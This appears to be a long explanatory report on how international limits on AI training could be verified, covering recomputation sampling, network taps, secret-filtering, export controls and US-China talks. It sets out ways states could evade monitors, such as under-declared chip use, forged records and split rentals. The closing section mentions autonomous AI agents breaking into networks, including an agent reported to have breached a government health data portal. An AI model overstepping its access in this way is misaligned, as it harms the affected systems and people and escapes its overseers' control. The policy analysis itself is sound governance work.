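Cankaya follows a single request to a finished model through the system. Training is harder to monitor because its heaviest traffic runs between groups of servers. The monitor would have to either tap much faster connections or treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit.

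### How many samples are enough?

The 90-day run contains 129,600 one-minute pieces. If 1% of them are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing the cheating. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the detection probability is about 95%. If only 0.1% of the pieces are false, the monitor needs about 3,000 checks for the same probability.

Three hundred one-minute pieces make up 0.23% of the run. A hundred trusted chips as fast as the originals could recompute them in about three weeks. If each piece were an hour long, recomputing 300 of them would take the same chips more than three years. Short pieces therefore take much less computation to check, but the state has to save more copies of the model. Saving a 10-terabyte copy every minute would take about 1.3 million terabytes of storage.

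Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of false work does not grow with the size of the data centre. But a legal limit on training is a fixed amount of computation, so it is a smaller percentage of a larger run. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 3% of this run, and about 90 checks would have a 95% chance of detecting that much false work. In a run ten times larger, the limit would be about 0.3%, and the monitor would need about 900 checks for the same chance.

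Sampling also misses work that the state leaves out of its records. Suppose the state declares that its chips ran at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, when they actually ran at 45% and finished in 80. Every sampled piece would recompute correctly, but the chips would have had ten free days, enough for nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Power readings could reveal the extra work, as could a good estimate of how fast the declared training should have gone, but Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the unsolved problems. On a cluster of this size, a 3% error in the estimate could hide as much computation as MIRI's entire limit.

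A state might also fabricate training records that pass a recomputation check even though the training did not happen as described. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues consider this problem open too.

### What fails when the host withholds a step

| The host withholds | The monitor can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| The chip register | How much computing the declared work should account for |
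| Hashes during the run | Whether the state wrote its records afterwards to fit the rules |
| A free choice of samples | Whether the rest of the run resembles the pieces on show |
| The model, data and code | Whether unaltered records are also true |
| Power and network measurements | Whether the chips did undeclared work |
| Logs and interviews | Whether a mismatch came from cheating or a fault |

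If a state allowed everything except recomputation, the monitor could use the millions of hashes it received to prove that nobody had changed the records since, but not that the records were true in the first place. The state might still appear to be cooperating well.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures. Like a refusal under a Security Council order, a missing record would not show whether the state was hiding anything, or what, since a disk failure could also explain the missing record.

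Technical faults would cause enough false alarms to matter. If one check in 10,000 fails for technical reasons, an honest state has about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Across 100 honest training runs with 300 checks each, about three would raise an alarm. Governments that treated every alarm as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, while a state that was cheating could blame real discrepancies on faulty equipment. Baker and colleagues propose a graduated response that starts with a request for clarification and can lead to closer inspection, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. Both sides would have to agree on this procedure, and on a normal rate of faults, before the first alarm.

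The checks also have to come early. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on declaring large training runs, Daley (2026) warns that a monitor is of no use if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### Low trust does not mean low cooperation

The published proposals differ in how much they require of the host, and the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI requires a great deal. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. The agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP limit and its registration rule for clusters above 16 H100s would cover many small sites. Monitoring them would be more practical if states consolidated their chips in fewer buildings, where inspectors could install taps and sensors. But consolidation would also show a rival where most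 of a state's AI computing was, and make it easier to attack.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues find that, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. They conclude that rules on AI development in data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. The host would have to take part in that effort, because someone has to install the equipment in its buildings.

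Cankaya assumes the least trust. In his worst case, the host government and all its companies work together to cheat, while the monitor's government tries to steal their secrets. Even so, guards or sensors must continuously watch who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. They must also watch the cables, the perimeter, and any radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. A state could accept this without trusting its rival, but it would still have to allow ongoing access to its data centre.

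Baker and colleagues also draw on a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. One idea is to encrypt a powerful model so that only chips with suitable security features can run it. This would let a monitor account for all its uses, but only if the chips are trustworthy. Another is to use measurements such as power draw to distinguish training models from running finished ones. Baker and colleagues find such measurements useful but too coarse to complete any of the four tasks.

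The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published on 24 November 2026. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers start by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. Agreement among researchers from both countries is a useful start, but neither government has agreed to an inspection as a result.

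### What anyone has tested

Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system, but his survey of earlier work shows that several parts exist in some form.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The Frankfurt stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to record trading traffic | A design that resists a hostile government |
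| Filters that remove hidden signals from network traffic | Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits, which is harder to subvert |
| Exact recomputation | Cankaya reproduced the output of one small language model | Efficient software that works for large training runs |
| Wiping chip memory between jobs | Early experiments | A reliable and fast procedure |

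Exact recomputation may be the weakest of these parts. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can change slightly with the order of the additions. Cankaya argues that a host can avoid expensive changes to its software if it records a few details, such as how many requests the chips processed together. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of his draft posted for discussion, objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software is enough to prevent an exact match. Developers would have to freeze all their software or test it again after every update, which would burden honest users as well as cheats. Cankaya tested one small model, which does not resolve the objection for a training run on thousands of chips. Approximate matching would be easier, but it would leave more room for forgery.

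Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress on such problems. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that selects and watches its staff.

### The same data reveal secrets

A monitor that can tell whether a training run was legal may also learn how the developer designed the model, what its users ask and which military projects share the data centre. Daley adds that chip inventories and network traffic could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even a series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially to an analyst who also has satellite images and hiring records.

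*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argued in 2021 that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. Daley thinks that with AI, the problem reinforces itself. A state that fears espionage restricts its data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis software makes both violations and secrets easier to detect.

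His remedy is filterability, which would keep such secrets separate from the evidence of compliance. The designs for AI monitoring include several methods meant to do this.

- The monitor receives hashes while the records stay in the host's building.
- Sealed computers examine the records and release only a short answer, such as whether the run was legal.
- With a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique, the host can prove a claim about a computation without revealing the private data behind it.

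Nuclear researchers have built sealed devices of this kind that analyse radiation from a warhead and give inspectors a yes-or-no answer. But Cankaya notes that three decades of work have not produced complex electronics that two rival states could both trust. His design therefore uses separate computers for each side instead of one shared machine.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, arguing that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true of some small computations, but proofs for large models still take a lot of computing time. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip needed 803 seconds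 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Ordinary proofs also tend to reveal the model's architecture.

Short answers can also leak information. A thousand yes-or-no results contain at most 1,000 bits, which is far too little to copy a model. But the answers to ten well-chosen questions can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, which might be enough to identify which of a state's data centres does military work. The host therefore needs to approve the questions as well as limit the answers.

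Hidden signals are a similar problem, though Cankaya thinks engineers could keep them below a few kilobits per second. That limit would protect the model far better than the ideas behind it. At one kilobit per second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, but sending a page of text describing a new training method would take less than half a minute.

Human auditors could ask more flexible questions than a fixed program, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors as a possibility. If AI agents became reliable enough, they could do the same work and then have their memory wiped.

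Daley does not claim that filterability is achievable against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, far short of a whole inspection system. No filter can control what an intelligence agency learns from other sources. But the methods do weaken the feedback loop he describes, because if the monitor can get more evidence without receiving more raw data, it can seek greater certainty without demanding more access.

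### Allowing use but not training

An agreement might ban training new models but let companies keep running finished ones. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes methods for monitoring such a rule, but several technical questions about those methods remain open.

One method uses the fact that training moves more data between chips than answering users does. Governments could remove the fast internal network from a data centre and cap the speed of the remaining connections. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 28 hours. If developers compressed the update a hundredfold, it would take 17 minutes. Nobody has shown how well compressed training works across thousands of separate groups of chips, so it is hard to predict how much the cap would slow prohibited training. A cap set for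 text could also block legitimate uses that need video.

Regular memory wipes would limit how much training a cheater could build up in each group of chips. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping its storage drives would take hours. Frequent wipes would make companies lose a lot of computing time.

Recomputation can confirm that a program ran, but not whether it was training a model. A list of approved models and programs would avoid this problem, since running anything else would be a violation. But someone would have to examine every new program before adding it to the list, and a state could disguise training as ordinary use.

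Zero-knowledge proofs may be more practical here than their computing overhead suggests. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original work, and the host sets aside 0.1% of its chips for proofs. It could then prove one in every billion tokens its models produce. If the monitor picked the tokens at random, a cheating host could expect to falsify about a billion before a check exposed it. For a model with a trillion parameters, producing a billion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of MIRI's limit. But the host would still have to show that the chips had done nothing else, and nobody has yet reproduced a large model's exact rounding inside such a proof.

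### Testing before negotiating

Negotiators will still have to decide how much undetected training they can accept, as they did with underground explosions in 1963. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. During the test-ban debates, critics pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion inside a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

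Joint tests could settle some of these disputes before governments commit to a position. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Shih and colleagues also discuss research that both countries could trust.

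The companies that would have to accept the equipment have shown some interest. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo develops verification hardware, so it stands to benefit from such support. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for more researchers, describes the field as tiny and short of talent and funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of hardware devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

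## Could monitoring of AI be imposed on a major power?

Every design for verifying AI training needs a government to let monitors put equipment in its data centres, and the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, can each veto a UN Security Council order to do so. The Council compelled Iraq to admit inspectors under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting against. The Charter requires a state to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but that rule does not cover binding orders under Chapter VII. The United States and China could also each block any attempt to abolish the veto, because every permanent member has to ratify an amendment to the Charter.

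The Security Council could still order monitoring in most other states. If the United States and China both regarded secret AI training in a third country as a threat to the peace, and no other permanent member objected, the Council could impose inspections there much as it did in Iraq. That country could fairly complain that the two leading AI powers had exempted themselves.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can recommend action to governments but cannot require it. It can also create investigative bodies. In 2016, after Russian vetoes had blocked the Security Council, the Assembly set up a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria, which then worked from outside the country for years. A similar body for AI could gather satellite images, company records and testimony, and publish its findings, but it could not require anyone to admit inspectors.

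A coalition of governments would have no right of entry either. But its members could give orders to their own companies, some of which supply things that other states need to build AI.

### Withholding chips, memory and machines

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the chipmaking equipment. The US government has used this position for years. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export control rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It covered high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment and extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department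 of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Such controls work best against states that import all their AI chips, which is nearly every state. China is a partial exception. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it as Chinese companies tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on foreign ones later, and an offer of H200s would win few concessions in a negotiation.

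Controls on machines and memory should stay useful longer, because China needs both to replace the chips it cannot buy. But they don't affect the chips and machines it already has. Suppose a government values imported chips at 20 and the harm from secrets exposed to inspectors at 15. It would accept inspectors in return for the chips. Once its own factories can replace half of the imports, access to imported chips is worth only 10 to it, and it would refuse.

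A more awkward problem with using chips as leverage is that the United States already withholds its best chips from China, whatever China does about AI safety. To get something in return, it would have to offer to sell them, and selling them would add to the computing power that an agreement was supposed to limit. It could require China to keep the new chips in registered data centres and let inspectors visit, but the arrangement still wouldn't cover Chinese-made chips.

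Almost nobody has comparable leverage over the United States. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could hurt American AI companies badly by withholding supplies, but all four depend on American military support. China does control much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. It restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the two governments were still discussing shipment levels at their September 2026 summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Getting inspectors into American AI laboratories would be a much larger demand than those made in a trade dispute.

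### Companies that run data centres abroad

Export controls mainly affect chips that suppliers have not yet delivered. A government may be able to reach chips already in use through the company that operates the data centre. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

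An American regulator could order such a company to identify its customers, keep records of large jobs or cut off a user. But it could not send inspectors into a building abroad without the host government's permission. That government could also take over the site or forbid the operator to hand over records.

Richardson and colleagues call the 48% an initial estimate based on public data. It is an average across many countries, so Washington cannot necessarily reach half the computing in each one. Its reach inside China is probably very small, because foreign cloud companies there have long had to work through local operators. Washington therefore has leverage over states that host American companies, and over Chinese companies that rent from them. That leverage weakens as a state hires domestic operators, even if the chips are still American.

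The same facts give host governments some power over the United States. They can inspect an American company's data centre on their own soil, but they would learn little there about training done in Texas or Virginia.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have made up for the shortage of good chips by renting them abroad, as Tencent did in Japan. An American rule against large rentals of this kind took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the main test in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such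 as China.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that American regulators use. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's 15,000 chips, each faster than an H100, would be at least twenty times the threshold. On the assumptions used earlier for training speeds, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI proposes. Satellites can't reliably find a site that small, but a supplier can ask the data centre who its customers are.

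If the data centre will not answer, regulators presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under this rule, a data centre that refuses to answer can lose its next delivery of chips, even though its silence proves nothing about the customer.

The rule also puts pressure on host governments. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is American and meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. When officials decide on licences for the first five, they will consider how well the country's export controls work and how much it helps with enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according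 to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A monitor would want that sort of information, but the promise can't be credited to the rule because it came first.

There are several ways around the rule. It counts data centres together only if they are linked, so a customer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Joining those chips for one training run might make the data centres count as linked, but somebody would have to notice. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. The rule also doesn't cover data centres that use no American technology, which will become more attractive as Chinese chips improve.

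The most serious side effect for a monitor may be that Chinese companies move their training to China, where no foreign operator or government keeps records of it. The rule may slow Chinese AI development and still leave outsiders knowing less about it. Data centres that already serve these customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it is too early to tell.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

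The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have not announced any limit on training or any inspection of each other's data centres.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. After the Washington summit later that month, both governments published almost the same sentences about next steps, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November. Both governments also promised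 a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Sharing a testing method would not give either side access to the other's models. A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

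The day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's official news agency quoted Xi in more general terms, saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

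TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The wording makes this difficult because "major" is undefined, and an officer who takes two seconds to approve each target a machine suggests, and never rejects one, is arguably involved. Even with better wording, an outsider watching a missile launch could not tell whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

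United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, said the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear on 3 December. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

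### Why neither government wants to slow down

When the heads of American AI companies called in September for slower development, China's foreign ministry described the appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, interpret this partly as fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

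Advisers close to the Chinese government have given more detailed objections. Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, said in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". He would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not AI progress as a whole. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. This would give China a say in the rules, and it could still veto any Security Council order against it.

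Trump's objections are at least as strong. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent treats safety talks and the AI race as separate matters, and says of the race, "We must stay ahead". Both remarks appear in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026).

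Each government could put some pressure on the other, but neither is asking for a limit that inspectors would check, so there is not yet an obligation to verify.

### Can pressure produce access?

The United States could plausibly use chip supply to pressure smaller states into accepting monitoring. Singapore and Malaysia need American chips for their data centre industries, and Washington can grant or refuse them. The access Washington wants is fairly modest: customer records, import figures and perhaps a visit. The Commerce Department would also act on a finding by itself, without a vote at the United Nations. It could refuse further licences or put a company on the Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods.

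The case that monitoring could be imposed is much weaker for China. Washington has the leverage, but that leverage weakens as China's own supply grows, and the access Washington would have to obtain in return is far more intrusive. The United States would also have to be willing to relax its controls when China complied. Iraq lost much of its reason to cooperate when it learned that sanctions would stay whatever it did about its weapons, and Chinese officials could take "We must stay ahead" to mean that US controls would stay too.

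Critics of pressure add that verification needs years of willing help from engineers, managers and officials, and that a government under economic attack will not give it. China's suspicion of containment supports this argument, as does the incentive to move computing to domestic data centres, where foreign law can't reach it. Trump and Xi still met amicably on the day the rental rule took effect, so this much pressure did not stop them from talking. But neither leader was asked to open a data centre to inspectors, so the meeting is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a request.

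Dropping export controls on chips would not get inspectors admitted either, because a state that gets chips without conditions has no new reason to accept inspection. Pressure seems most likely to help when the demand is narrow, the state can meet it without exposing much else, and the pressure stops once the state complies. Current American controls on China are instead meant to preserve a lead.

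### Who would punish a major power?

Even if an agreement existed and a monitor proved that China had exceeded the limit, China could veto any penalty in the Security Council. The United States and its allies could cut off more chips, machines and cloud services, but they have already imposed much of that penalty for other reasons.

Domestic production would weaken the penalty further. If it cut a violator's loss from 30 to 10 in the earlier inspection game, the detection probability needed to deter a gain of 10 would rise from 25% to 50%. The monitor would then need better access, and the coalition would have less to offer in exchange for it.

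If the United States were the violator, China could restrict rare earths or raise tariffs, and the General Assembly could pass a critical resolution. It is hard to imagine these measures stopping a training run that the White House considered vital. Threats of force got inspectors into Iraqi buildings, but threatening to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk a far greater disaster than most violations would.

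The most credible response is probably for the other side to resume its own training. This needs no vote, and both governments know it could happen quickly. But it would deter only a state that valued the restraint on its rival, and such a state already had some reason to accept the agreement.

### Starting with incident notices

An agreement to report accidents requires much less of both sides. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent did something similar, breaching a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague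 Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Gong likewise wants them to align their definitions of an AI accident. These steps are small, but the two governments may not be able to agree on much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most they can achieve.

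Exchanging notices requires no leverage and gives nobody access to a data centre. Notices are useful even if nobody punishes violations, because a hospital that receives a warning can protect its own network. Neither side would learn from them whether the other was training a forbidden model, but each could learn something about the other's honesty. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Chinese investigators might find the traces and could check whether Washington had reported it. An accident that stayed inside an American or Chinese laboratory would leave no traces abroad, so the other government would know of it only if someone disclosed it.
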